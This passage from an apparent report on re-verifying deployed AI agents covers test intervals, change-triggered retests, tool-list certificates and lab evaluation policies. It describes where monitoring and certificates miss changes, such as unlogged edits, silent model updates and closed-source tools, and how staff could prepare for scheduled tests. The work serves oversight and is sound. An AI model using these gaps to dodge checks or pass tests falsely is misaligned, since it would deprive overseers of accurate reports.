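Testing weekly and testing yearly cost about the same, nearly four times the minimum. If the typical weekly movement doubled to 0.172, q would quadruple and the best interval would halve to 3.7 weeks. A cheaper test also shortens the best interval, to about 13 days at $250 a test. Continuous testing makes sense only if tests cost almost nothing or the agent changes extremely fast.

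The formula assumes that a test's sampling error is small next to the drift between tests, which seems safe for Zara. Individual interviews vary by about 0.89 standard deviations, so a batch of 300 leaves an error variance of about 0.0026, compared with 0.054 from 7.4 weeks of drift. Even a batch of 30, at the same price, would only shorten the best interval to 6.8 weeks. But with so few interviews, the firm would never know the score well. The uncertainty remaining just after a test, P₀, would cost about $380 a week with 30 interviews, compared with about $50 with 300.

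The dollar amounts are invented because Zhang and Esposito did not observe the cost of a batch or the loss from uncertainty. For the same reason, they did not calculate a best interval. But $4,000 is realistic for a test that people grade. The recruitment firm, micro1, paid its reviewers $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 every two weeks, roughly the time between batches.

κ is much harder to estimate, but a firm can run the formula backwards to see what its present schedule implies. At $4,000 a test, a fortnightly schedule is best if κ is about $270,000 a week. Zara conducted roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week, so this would mean that misjudging the agent by a full standard deviation costs $3 to $8 per interview. If managers find that figure plausible, the schedule is reasonable. If they think the true figure is a few cents, they are testing too often.

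### If the agent changes suddenly

Now suppose the agent stays the same until something breaks. Harmful changes arrive at random at a rate of λ a week, and each costs L a week until a test finds it. A change is about equally likely to occur at any point between two tests, so it goes unnoticed for an average of h/2 weeks. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives the same result for machines that an operator inspects at regular intervals. The weekly cost is therefore about

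c/h + λLh/2,

and the best interval is

h* ≈ √(2c/(λL)).

Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 changes a year by tracking log probabilities. At that rate, if each change costs $5,000 a week and a test still costs $4,000, λL is (0.86/52) × $5,000, about $83, and h* is √(8,000/83), about 9.8 weeks. The approximation works because two changes within ten weeks would be unusual at this rate.

The rate is only a rough guide. Some of the counted changes may have been harmless or even improvements, which would make 9.8 weeks too short. But the count also leaves out smaller changes and any changes outside the model.

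The best interval also depends on the provider. Fireworks' rate of 2.2 changes a year would give an interval of about 6 weeks. xAI's rate of 0.4 a year would give about 14 weeks, although that rate is based on a single change. The study found no changes at OpenAI, so the formula would give an infinite interval. But if changes arrive independently, finding none in 6.9 years is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.43 a year, so a cautious firm would still test about every 14 weeks.

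A test can also miss a change. If each test has an independent chance β of finding it, the average time until discovery is h(1/β − 1/2). A test that finds 80% of changes should run every 8 weeks, and one that finds 40% every 4.9 weeks. Missed changes are a realistic concern for the firm because its 400-invoice test has limited power to detect small declines. Even at its best interval, the 40% test results in a total cost of about $1,630 a week, twice that of a perfect test at the same price. Adding invoices to each test may be cheaper than running a weak test more often.

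If an agent both drifts gradually and changes suddenly, the weekly losses from the two add up, and the best interval is √(2c/(κq + λL)), or 5.9 weeks with the figures above. The firm should not count the same change in both q and λ.

### Factories, generators and age of information

The idea is much older than AI agents. Factory workers who use control charts measure a few items at regular intervals, plot the average, and look for a fault if the average crosses a limit. Acheson Duncan's *The Economic Design of X̄ Charts used to Maintain Current Control* (1956) is the classic source for choosing such a schedule by cost.

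*An Algorithm for the Determination of the Economic Design of X-Charts* (Goel, Jain and Wu, 1968) uses Duncan's model to calculate the sample size, alarm limit and sampling interval together. A factory can also use the method to see how sensitive the cost is to departures from the optimum. *Determining the most appropiate [sic] sampling interval for a Shewhart X-chart* (1986), also based on Duncan's model, links the best interval to the current rate of sudden shifts and proposes a procedure for changing the interval. An AI firm could similarly test more often while its provider is making many changes.

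Duncan's factory process jumps from good to bad, as in the sudden-change formula. Zhang and Esposito apply the same reasoning to an agent that drifts.

Inspection theory deals with failures that only an inspection can reveal. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* simplifies the problem by replacing separate inspection dates with an inspection rate that can vary over time. It gives an explicit solution when losses grow in proportion to the time a failure goes undetected. It also gives a minimax solution, which minimizes the worst-case cost, for an operator who does not know how likely a failure is.

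Because an agent's abilities can change at different speeds, the firm may need to re-verify them at different intervals. It might run a cheap automatic test of standard invoices every two weeks and a more expensive test of unusual requests every few months.

Engineers who design sensor networks have a related measure called age of information, which is the time since the newest available reading. Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu (2017) point out in *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation over a Channel* that a reading's age does not fully determine how much the signal has changed since.

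Age is a good guide to error when the signal is a random walk and the dates of the readings do not depend on the signal. The expected squared error is then proportional to age. The gradual formula, where each week adds q, assumes this. *Sampling for Data Freshness Optimization* (2018) notes that the relationship no longer holds when the choice of dates depends on the signal.

A firm would benefit from departing from a regular testing schedule. Sun and colleagues prove that the best policy is to take a new reading once the signal has moved far enough from the last one. If readings arrive instantly, this policy cuts the average squared error to a third of what the same number of regular readings would give. A firm can't follow it exactly, because it doesn't know how far its agent has drifted until it runs a test. But monitoring gives some evidence of drift, and the firm could get part of the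 benefit by testing earlier when that evidence looks bad.

The measure in *The Age of Incorrect Information* (2019) is a closer match for sudden changes. Its penalty grows only while the recorded state is wrong, so an old but accurate profile incurs none. If the penalty rises steadily over time, this is like charging L for each week after a change. The firm can rarely calculate the penalty as it goes, since it would have to know when the profile became wrong. No single measure suits every system, and *Information Freshness for Timely Detection of Status Changes* (2020) describes the search for a universal one as an open problem.

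### How fast one agent changed

Zhang and Esposito estimated Zara's drift rate from 14 batches of interviews, after removing the effect of changing reviewers. They then used the firm's records to check how much of the movement in the score could be explained by new versions of the agent, released on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July 2026. If these releases caused most of the movement, allowing the score to jump by any amount on those dates should have greatly reduced the estimated drift.

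| Score may jump freely at | Typical weekly movement (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 0.075 | 0.041 to 0.142 |
| The three releases | 0.086 | 0.041 to 0.180 |
| The three releases and late May | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.151 |

Most of the change happened between logged releases. The largest step, a rise of 0.34 standard deviations, came in late May, about seven weeks after the April release. Someone may have changed the live system without recording it in the code, the vendor may have updated the model under the same name, or the mix of interviews may have changed. The April release may also have taken several batches to show its full effect.

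Zhang and Esposito used the 0.086 estimate to calculate how long a test stays informative. They counted a change as large if it matched the rise of 0.20 standard deviations that coincided with the April release, the largest at any release. Without further tests or releases, the typical error in the estimate of Zara's score would reach 0.18 after four weeks, 0.25 after eight and 0.30 after twelve. It would pass 0.20 after about five weeks, and the firm could then no longer tell whether a change that large had taken place.

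The five-week figure leaves out the cost of tests and mistakes, so it is not a recommended re-verification interval. It is also very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 21 weeks across the 95% interval for the drift rate.

The rate of critical failures, such as a lost recording, changed more slowly. It typically moved by 0.76 percentage points a week outside releases. After twelve weeks without a test, the last measured rate would typically be off by 2.9 points. The rate varied by only about four points over the whole study, so a firm that waited that long could not tell whether its current rate was near the top or bottom of that range.

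The last row of the table is a problem for the gradual model. If the score is also allowed to jump in late May, the remaining data are consistent with no drift, so the overall score seems to have moved in a few steps. The choice of testing schedule therefore depends largely on how one treats a single fortnight. With the costs used earlier, the drift estimate of zero would mean no scheduled tests, while its upper limit of 0.151 would mean testing about every four weeks.

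Sudden jumps in capability affect the estimate of q, the drift rate, more than they affect the interval formula. If jumps arrive at random and are equally likely to go up or down, the expected squared error still grows steadily with time, so the best interval for a given q is the same. But a few months of data may include one large jump or none, which would make the estimated drift rate far too high or far too low. After five weeks, the firm's agent will probably be the same, with some chance that it is very different.

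### If the firm can only guess the drift rate

A firm that has just deployed an agent has no history from which to estimate q, but the cost curve is flat near its minimum, so moderate errors in q add little cost. If the firm's interval is r times the best one, its cost from testing and drift is (r + 1/r)/2 times the minimum. An interval twice or half the best length costs 25% more, and because of the square root, the estimate of q would have to be off by a factor of four to produce that interval.

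Zara's estimate is therefore more useful than it looks. The best interval would be 15.4 weeks if the true weekly movement were 0.041, and 3.5 weeks if it were 0.180. In either case, a firm that re-verified every 7.4 weeks would pay about 29% more than the minimum. A tenfold error in κ is quite possible and would raise the cost to about 74% above the minimum.

A new firm could begin with frequent tests and lengthen the interval as it learns how the agent drifts. Seven tests give six changes to measure. If drift is gradual and sampling error is negligible, the true weekly movement probably lies between about 0.6 and 2.2 times the estimate from those changes, which is close enough to set a reasonable schedule. If the agent changes in rare steps, none may occur during the seven tests, so the firm should keep a maximum interval between tests however stable the results look.

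People who maintain other machine-learning systems face a similar problem when deciding whether to retrain a model. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, explain that the decision is hard because there are few past examples, nobody knows how the data will change, and the cost of poor performance is difficult to state. They found that retraining after every detected change works well when retraining is cheap but is far too frequent when it is expensive. Their own method, which forecasts how the old and new models will perform and accounts for the uncertainty in those forecasts, did better than existing methods on seven data sets.

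In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026), a policy that acted only when the data and the model's performance called for it cut costs by about 73% compared with retraining every year. That figure rests on assumed costs and nine years of data from one loan dataset, and Rahman and Tabassum compared many alarm settings on those same years, so a new user should expect a smaller saving. The comparison is also with retraining, which changes a model rather than only measuring it as a test does. Still, both studies suggest starting with the formula and adjusting the interval as evidence comes in.

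### If one mistake could be ruinous

The gradual formula assumes that losses rise smoothly as the firm's beliefs become less accurate. Zhang and Esposito call it a monitoring rule and warn that it does not solve the firm's full problem, in which losses can be nonlinear and repairs cost money.

The accounting firm's rule has a cut-off at 90%, so the firm needs to know how likely it is that the success rate has fallen below that. Suppose the rate typically moves by half a percentage point a week, and each test has a standard error of 1.1 points. Nine weeks after a score of 93%, the chance that the true rate is below 90% is about 5%. After a score of 91%, it is about 30%. If losses grow in proportion to the shortfall below 90%, a perfect test at nine weeks is worth about eight times as much after the lower score. The firm should therefore retest much sooner after scoring 91%, even though the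 drift rate and the cost of a test are the same in both cases.

Rare disasters are a more serious problem. Suppose a change in the model would create a 1-in-200 chance each week of a fraud that costs $1 million. The expected loss is $5,000 a week, so the sudden-change formula again gives an interval of 9.8 weeks. The formula treats this risk like a certain loss of $5,000 a week, even though a small firm might survive months of that loss but go bankrupt after one fraud.

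An alternative is to limit the chance that the record is wrong. Nakagawa (1980) takes this approach with a standby electric generator, which is useless if it has failed by the time someone needs it. The operator checks it often enough to keep the probability of an unnoticed failure below a set limit. If harmful changes arrive at a constant rate λ, and p is the highest acceptable probability that one has happened since the last test, the longest interval is

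h = −ln(1 − p)/λ.

At 0.86 changes a year, the chance of a change within 9.8 weeks is about 15%. Keeping it below 5% requires a test every 3.1 weeks, and keeping it below 1% requires one about every four days. At $4,000 a test, staying under the 1% limit would cost about $6,600 a week. The firm would do better to prevent the disaster in another way, such as having a person phone the supplier before anyone changes its bank details.

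### If nobody acts on the result

Zhang and Esposito prove that a test has no value if the firm would do the same thing whatever the result. Repair here includes returning to an older model version, having the clerk check more entries, or switching the agent off. If the accounting firm has already decided to do none of these, its best choice is not to re-verify the agent at all.

Being able to make more repairs does not always make a test more valuable. In Zhang and Esposito's example, an agent has two possible faults. One of them costs 10, but nobody knows which, and each repair costs 1. If the firm can make no repairs, a test is worth nothing. If it can make only one, it has to guess without a test, and its expected gain is 4. A test that identified the fault would raise the gain to 9, so the test is worth 5. If the firm can make both repairs, it gains 8 without a test and 9 with one, so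 the test is worth only 1.

At micro1, test results arrived about every fortnight, but the live agent changed only three times in five months. This suggests that repairs were scarcer than test results, although bundling changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern. The records also do not show that test results prompted repairs. Engineers made 63% of their recorded groups of code changes within a week after reviewers had finished about half of a batch, compared with the 67% expected by chance.

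Testing more often does not reduce the cost of slow repairs. In the gradual model, acting on information d weeks late adds κqd to the weekly cost at any test interval. With κq at $148, a six-week delay adds about $890 a week. Cutting the delay to two weeks would save about $590 a week, which is more than the firm spends on tests at the best interval.

It is also hard to say whether micro1's tests paid for themselves. By September, candidates were filing about 428 fewer interview-related support tickets a month than expected from the spring pattern. If handling a ticket costs $100, the tests covered the reviewers' pay as long as they caused at least 18% of that reduction. Zhang and Esposito cannot tell whether they did, because the firm had no comparable untested agent. The average reduction from June to September was also much smaller, so the break-even share would be higher over that period.

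### If someone can prepare for the test

Another weakness of a regular schedule is that people can prepare for it. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi studied US nursing homes in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*. Inspections there are usually unannounced but tend to follow a predictable schedule. Homes made less effort just after an inspection and more as the next one approached, and patients' survival followed the same pattern.

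People might prepare for a scheduled test, though the invoice agent itself probably does not. A contractor who runs the agent could assign extra staff to correct its entries that week, or the firm's own developers could adjust the prompt just beforehand. The test would then overstate how well the agent performs the rest of the time.

Random timing makes tests harder to anticipate but costs more. *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity* (Viscolani, 1992) gives the example of a taxpayer who would start paying just before an inspection if its date were known. Under a fully random schedule, the chance of a test is the same every day, regardless of when the last one was. The average wait between a harmful change and the next test is therefore a full average interval, compared with half an interval under a regular schedule. The best average interval becomes √(c/(λL)), which is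 shorter than the best regular interval by a factor of √2.

In the earlier example, the average interval falls from 9.8 weeks to 7.0, and the weekly cost rises from about $810 to $1,150. The extra $340 a week pays for unpredictability, which is worth the money only if preparation would otherwise make the results misleading.

The economics paper *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator inspecting a firm that cares about its reputation and can choose how hard to work on quality. Regular reviews are best if the regulator mainly wants information, because an inspection soon after the last one reveals little. Random inspections are best if it mainly wants to keep the firm working on quality. If both matter, the best policy is to leave the firm alone for a fixed period after each inspection and then include random inspections.

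In Ball and Knoepfle's model, from *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, predictable inspections are best if effort mainly produces breakthroughs, and random ones are best if it mainly prevents breakdowns. Keeping an accounting agent reliable looks much more like preventing breakdowns.

A firm that tests its own agent mainly wants information, so a regular schedule is usually sensible. It can make the dates somewhat less predictable by choosing each interval at random between, say, 8 and 12 weeks. This lengthens the average wait to discover a change by only about 1% compared with testing every 10 weeks, but everyone would still know that no test was coming in the first eight weeks after each test. A client that tests a contractor's agent has more reason to use fully random dates.

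AI developers face this question when outsiders inspect them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) considers how independent evaluators with employee-like access should examine a developer's internal systems. Its options for timing include regular visits, visits after particular events, and unannounced visits at the evaluator's discretion. It recommends continuous assessment and, in the interim, regular visits of flexible length with follow-ups after major events. Under the formulas, continuous assessment makes sense where systems change quickly and mistakes could be extremely costly. An accounting firm whose test costs $4,000 and whose clerk approves every entry has much less reason to pay for it.

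## Re-verifying when something changes

A regular schedule spaces tests evenly, but the accounting firm knows that some weeks are riskier than others. If it moves the invoice agent to a new model, it should not wait seven weeks to check that the agent still works. It could test after every change it knows about, or whenever a monitor raises an alarm, but each rule misses some drift that another would catch.

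| When the firm tests | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| On fixed dates | Any lasting change that the test covers, eventually | Faults that begin and end between two dates |
| After a known change | Harm from the firm's own edits and from announced updates | Unlogged changes, and habits the agent learns from its notes |
| After an alarm | Sudden changes in the model's outputs or in common errors | Slow decline, and changes in abilities the work rarely uses |

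*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a typical rule for retesting after a change. A company keeps a fixed set of important test cases, including past failures, and runs them automatically whenever it changes the model, its provider, the prompt templates or the way the system ranks retrieved documents. It also runs them after any major update to the documents themselves. The company checks the new outputs for specific problems, such as new factual errors or weaker refusals, but doesn't require them to match the old ones word for word. It then accepts the change or reverses it.

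Re-verifying an agent when something changes works only if somebody knows about the change. Zara, the job-interviewing agent in *Reliability of AI Agents*, changed mostly between logged releases, so a firm that tested it only after releases would have taken about seven weeks to notice the largest change.

### Combining the rules in tiers

The firm can combine the three rules by using tests of different sizes:

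1. Every hour, software sends a few short prompts to the provider's API and compares the answers with the March reference. It also tracks the agent's tool calls and errors.
2. After an alarm or a minor change, the firm runs a short test, costing perhaps $250, on the kinds of invoice most likely to suffer.
3. The firm runs the full $4,000 test if the short test finds a problem, after any major change, and whenever the record reaches its expiry date.

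*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, similarly combines monitoring, an assessment of each change, and revalidation in proportion to the risk. It describes exhaustive testing as generally infeasible, so even a full test covers only a selection of cases. It recommends including typical cases, borderline cases, foreseeable misuse, and rare but serious failures.

To see what the tiers might save, suppose again that 0.86 harmful changes a year each cost the firm $5,000 a week until it finds them. With only full tests, at the best interval of 9.8 weeks, tests and losses together cost about $810 a week. Suppose the hourly probe helps the firm find 70% of harmful changes within three days and raises one false alarm a month. The scheduled tests then only have to find the other 30%, so their best interval lengthens to 18 weeks. The total cost falls to about $580 a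 week, including about $60 for short tests.

Much of that saving depends on the short test being accurate. If it wrongly clears the agent after half of the real alarms, the scheduled tests have to detect 65% of the changes, and the total cost rises to about $750 a week. Passing a short test should therefore not delay the next full test.

### What to put in the small tests

*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes a probe that covers the whole agent. It summarises each run as a fingerprint of measures such as how often the agent called each tool and how many steps it took. An agent may have 20 to 40 of these measures, but in preliminary experiments they behaved like only three to eight independent ones, so a few runs may be enough to reveal a change.

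For the short test, the firm could use the method in *CASPER* (2026), which sorts test cases into groups and ranks the groups by how likely a particular change is to harm performance on them. If the firm edited the instructions on credit notes, it would probably test credit notes first. The method worked with several kinds of change and several test budgets. However, the paper leaves changes to tools, document retrieval and model settings for future work, and agents often change in those ways.

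Past failures also belong in the short test, but they can be hard to reproduce because the model's answers vary and the tools return new data. *Chronicle* (2026) records a failed run and replays it later, running the new code at chosen steps and supplying everything else from the recording. If the firm writes code to fix the American-date error, it can replay that invoice after every later edit. In a trial with six recorded failures, these tests flagged every version that lacked the fix and accepted the fixed versions and harmless edits. But a replay that supplies the old model's answers can't show what a new model would do, so replays are much more useful after a code change than after a model update.

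### Capability-bound certificates

A change rule fails if someone adds a tool and forgets to tell the person who runs the tests. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a way to enforce the rule with software, by tying an agent's access to the exact list of tools it had when someone approved it. It uses a hash, a short string that software computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a completely different string. The method works as follows:

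1. The issuer of the certificate lists every tool the agent may use, with its name, version, permissions and a hash of its code.
2. The issuer puts the list into a standard order and format and hashes the whole list.
3. The issuer stores this hash in a digital certificate, along with the model's provider, name and version, and start and end dates, and signs the certificate.
4. When the agent asks for access to something protected, such as the firm's ledger, the software guarding it hashes the agent's current tool list in the same way.
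5. The software compares the two hashes and refuses access if they differ. It also checks the signatures, the agent's level of trust, and whether anyone has revoked the certificate.

If H(t) is the hash of the tool list at time t, the agent gets access only if

H(t) = H_cert,

where H_cert is the hash in the certificate.

Suppose the invoice agent has five tools on 1 March and someone adds the exchange-rate tool in April. The hashes no longer match, so the agent loses access to the ledger until a responsible person approves the new list. The firm can require a new test before that approval. Comparing hashes also detects a change in a tool's code when its name and version stay the same, if the issuer could hash the code.

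The hash deliberately leaves out memories and preferences. Zhou argues that an agent's tools determine what it can do, while its context, which changes with every interaction, determines what it chooses to do. Including memories would also be impractical. If the clerk corrects 7% of the firm's 2,000 weekly invoices, the agent writes 140 notes a week, and each one would change the hash and lock the agent out. But notes can change an agent's behaviour a great deal, as the experiments with stored memory showed, so a matching hash is no evidence that the agent still works as it did in March. The certificate doesn't record the system prompt either.

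Some changes to tools and models also go undetected. For a closed-source tool, the issuer can hash only the public description, so the vendor can rewrite the tool without changing the hash. A provider can also change a model without changing its name or version. Zhou suggests rerunning recorded inputs and comparing the new answers with the old ones, but this works much better for some models than for others. At temperature 0, repeated answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed on 98.7% of characters on average, while those from Kimi K2.5 agreed on 16.9%.

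Zhou built a working version and tested it with seven attacks on a group of five agents that used real Claude models. The system caught all seven, five of them through the certificate, including an added tool and a switch to a smaller model. It raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs and added about a hundredth of a second to a one-minute run. Since Zhou designed both the attacks and the defence, the results mainly show that the mechanism works as intended. The normal runs don't show how often harmless tool updates would lock out an agent in ordinary use.

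That could happen often. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year, which takes almost no computing time. But if the accounting firm ran a $250 test for each one, it would spend $130,000 a year. Zhou suggests accepting any minor version of a tool, or using short-lived certificates that renew automatically. Both reduce the work by letting some changes through without a person's approval, which weakens the guarantee that made the certificate useful.

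### Validity windows and partial retests

The Agent Reliability Profile, the proposed record for agents in financial services, covers more kinds of change. It has a validity window and an invalidation list, and it lapses when the window ends or a listed change occurs, whichever comes first. Hsu and colleagues give example profiles for a coding agent and an agent that reviews alerts about financial crime. Each lasts one month, or until a material change to the model, tools or controls. With the costs used earlier for gradual drift, a monthly full test would cost the accounting firm only about 14% more than testing at the best interval.

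Hsu and colleagues say that a profile would ordinarily become void if the agent moved into a new area of work, became able to take a more consequential kind of action, or lost a critical control. New access, a new owner, new ways for agents to delegate to each other, or any change to the model or harness that could alter the behaviour tested would also void it. In their example, the vendor of a bank's payments agent releases a new model version. The bank suspends the profile until someone retests the agent, and its governance committee sees the suspension the same day.

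They also want profiles to distinguish changes that void the record from those that need only a partial retest and those that have no effect. Where to draw these lines is one of their open research questions. For the invoice agent, the firm might decide as follows:

| Change | Effect on the March profile | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | Void | Runs the full test |
| A tool that pays suppliers | Void | Writes new tests, because the old ones did not cover moving money |
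| No more approval by the clerk | Void | Reassesses the risk, then runs the full test |
| A tool that looks up exchange rates | Partly out of date | Retests foreign invoices and a sample of others |
| A new colour for the clerk's approval button | None | Records the change |

The sample of other invoices matters because a change can cause errors in unexpected places. For example, the agent might start looking up exchange rates for domestic invoices. If the new tool caused errors on 3% of the other invoices, a random sample of 100 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those errors. The partial retest should also run the task from start to finish. *VITAL* warns that later steps may build on an early error and produce a result that looks consistent but is wrong.

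*R-BED* (2026) applies the same idea to each piece of evidence instead of the whole profile. Each entry in its register lists the parts of the system that the evidence depends on, how critical each part is, a review date, and sometimes a fixed expiry date. When a part changes, that list and the size of the change determine whether the firm only has to record the change, ask a person to confirm that the evidence still holds, or run the test again. A new exchange-rate tool would therefore not invalidate the results for poor scans. The weakness is that someone has to list the dependencies correctly in advance.

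Old logs can sometimes replace new runs. Suppose the firm adds a rule that stops the agent on any invoice above $10,000 until the clerk approves the amount. The logs show how many past invoices the rule would have stopped, but they can't show what the agent would have done next, such as splitting an invoice into two smaller entries, because nothing had stopped it at that point before. *agent-risk* (2026) works out what existing logs imply about a changed agent and which new runs the firm still needs.

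Under the scheme proposed by Hsu and colleagues, a material change to a shared platform would void the platform's profile and every agent profile that depends on it. That could be many profiles, since they report that 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents on its platform. They therefore want platforms to record which agents use which parts, so that a small update affects only the agents that use the changed part.

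### Renewal as paperwork or as a test

An expiry date is useful only if someone has to check the agent before renewing the record. *TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes a public registry where an agent must complete a sample task to prove its abilities before it can join. Its owner must later renew its details and the evidence of its abilities at "defined intervals", though the paper does not say how long these are. If the owner fails to renew, the registry can mark the agent as expired or inactive while keeping its history.

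The proposal by Goenka and colleagues doesn't make clear whether renewal requires a new task. When an owner updates an agent, the process they describe checks the owner's signature and then updates the record, but they don't mention testing the agent's abilities again. An agent's registry entry could therefore be current even though its test result is old. They have not yet measured how the registry performs, and they list the reuse of expired evidence among the attacks that still need study.

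Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, make renewing a certification depend on new data. They consider two agents that work together and need to mean the same thing by a term such as "high-risk". Both agents apply the term to the same cases, and the term passes if the upper confidence limit on their rate of contradiction is low enough. The simulations used a threshold of 5% at 95% confidence, so even a term with no contradictions needed at least 52 comparisons to pass. The agents repeat the test on recent cases at scheduled intervals, and any term that fails loses its certification. The paper does not set the interval, because it depends on how fast the agents and their work change.

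They tested this in a simulation with two agents and six colour terms. After one agent's use of a term drifted, disagreement on certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Retesting removed the drifted term and brought disagreement back to about 2%, but left the agents with fewer terms to rely on. The 4.6% average was still below the 5% limit, so checking only the average would have missed the problem. The accounting firm has the same reason to renew its results separately for each type of invoice. In a further experiment with real language models, certification reduced disagreement by 51%, but the tests of drift and renewal used only simulated agents.

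*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) combines an expiry date with a rule that ends a claim when the model changes. An agent's claim about its reliability might last 30 days, but a new version of the underlying model would end it immediately. If the model is replaced without notice, only the expiry date or a separate check for drift would limit how long people rely on the old claim. The paper is conceptual and reports no new measurements.

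| Scheme | What ends the record | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou's certificates | A different tool list or model version, or the end date | Working prototype and attacks designed by its author |
| Agent Reliability Profile | One month in the examples, or a material change | Proposal |
| TessIndex | Failure to renew at an unstated interval | Proposal |
| Retesting of shared terms | Failure on recent cases | Simulation |
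| Mittal's expiring claims | 30 days in the example, or a new model version | Proposal |

None of these studies followed a real agent for months to see whether its record lapsed at the right time. The prototype shows that software can enforce a change rule with little overhead, and the simulation shows that retesting can find planted drift, but how long a record should last is still largely a matter of judgement.

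### Which changes are material

Most of these schemes need someone to decide which changes matter. Hsu and colleagues include any model or harness change that "can alter tested behavior". Almost any prompt edit can do that, so a literal reading would require a new test after every edit. A looser reading leaves the decision to whoever is making the change, who often wants to release it quickly. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that companies have reasons to classify their agents favourably.

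The choice also arises outside testing. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes records of the terms that one agent accepts before using another. A record can expire on a set date, after a new version, after a change in capability, or after any change at all. Expiry after any change is the safest option in theory, but people may stop taking frequent renewals seriously. Kadaboina once built a system that made users accept new terms of service whenever a company changed them, and the median user spent less than four seconds on the page. A manager who has to renew an agent's profile every few days might well give it as little attention.

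If the accounting firm instead ignores changes that seem minor, their effects can add up. Suppose it retests only when an edit is likely to lower the success rate by at least one percentage point. The agent's true success rate on 1 March is 93%. Over the next ten weeks, staff make ten small edits to the prompt, each adding a rule about one supplier after a complaint. Each edit fixes the complaint but makes the agent slightly worse at other invoices, which lowers its overall success rate by 0.4 points. The staff correctly judge each edit to be below the threshold, so they don't retest. After the eighth edit, the agent is below the firm's 90% limit, and after the tenth it is at 89%.

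Testing after each edit might not help. If the firm reruns its 400 invoices three times each, it can treat a fall of more than about 1.4 points as unlikely to be chance. The table shows roughly how often it would see such a fall, depending on which version it uses for comparison.

| Edits so far | True success rate | Chance of noticing a fall from the previous version | Chance of noticing a fall from the March version |
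|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 91.8% | 8% | 39% |
| 5 | 91.0% | 8% | 80% |
| 8 | 89.8% | 8% | 99% |
| 10 | 89.0% | 8% | Almost 100% |

If the firm compares each version with the one before, it will spend $40,000 on ten full tests and have little chance of noticing any particular step. If it instead compares the current version with the March one after every fifth edit, it will spend $8,000 and probably notice the decline while the agent is still above 90%.

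The example is deliberately unfavourable, because all ten edits push the success rate in the same direction. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower it by 0.4 points, the typical total change would be only about 1.3 points. But edits made for the same reason may well have the same side effect. For instance, every new supplier rule makes the prompt longer and may make the model follow the older rules less reliably.

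Edits can also conflict. The third might tell the agent to use the date printed on each document, while the eighth tells it to date every credit note by its original invoice. Either could work well alone, but an agent given both has to guess which date to use for a credit note. The firm therefore has to test the current prompt with all its edits, because testing each edit separately against the March prompt would miss the conflict.

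A sensible compromise is to collect minor edits and release them together every few weeks, with one test for the whole group. If the group fails because of a single bad edit, the firm can find it by removing half the edits and testing again, then repeating the process on the half that contains the fault. With ten edits, this takes three or four more tests. This search would not work for the ten supplier rules, because each does too little harm for a test of this size to detect. The firm would do better to return to the March prompt and put back only the rules it needs.

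An expiry date limits how far small changes can build up before anyone checks them. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a profile could lapse automatically after a set number of days unless someone reasserts or revalidates it. With a 30-day limit and one edit a week, at most five edits could accumulate, lowering the success rate by two points in this example. But reasserting a profile may take only a signature, which would let the edits keep building up, so the limit works only if renewal requires a test. The firm should compare the result with the March record as well as with the last renewal. If it compares only with the last renewal, the agent could lose two points a month on something for which the firm has set no minimum, such as reading poor scans, and each renewal might look acceptable.

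## Re-evaluation rules in company policies and law

The accounting firm can choose when to retest its invoice agent. The companies that develop the underlying models have published their own rules, which mostly concern whether a model could help someone do severe harm. In some industries, the law also determines when a changed system needs a new assessment.

### From compute multiples to judgement

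The earliest rules were numerical. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for new tests whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is the computation used in training, with better algorithms counted as extra computation. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests at each doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for tests at each sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

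When a rule requires a test after effective compute grows by a set multiple, the time between tests depends on how fast effective compute grows. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses ninefold growth a year as an illustration, with computation and algorithms each contributing a factor of three. At that rate, effective compute doubles in about 3.8 months, quadruples in 7.6 and grows sixfold in 9.8, so the three-month rules would usually have applied first. They also covered gains that need no new training, such as those from a better harness.

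The three-month interval proved too short for Anthropic. In 2024 it finished one round of evaluations three days late because, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), its teams used the time to get better results from the model. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. It also dropped a sixfold buffer in training compute, meant to cover growth between tests, because it could not confidently predict how large the buffer needed to be.

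Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version that took effect on 8 July contains neither the fourfold multiple nor the six-month rule for accumulated improvements. The company now commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. It says it rewrote the policy partly because it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and partly because fixed lists of safeguards proved too rigid.

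Each Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models, and some internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic must produce an additional analysis if it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. It must also do so if it finds that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. It then has 30 days to publish the analysis.

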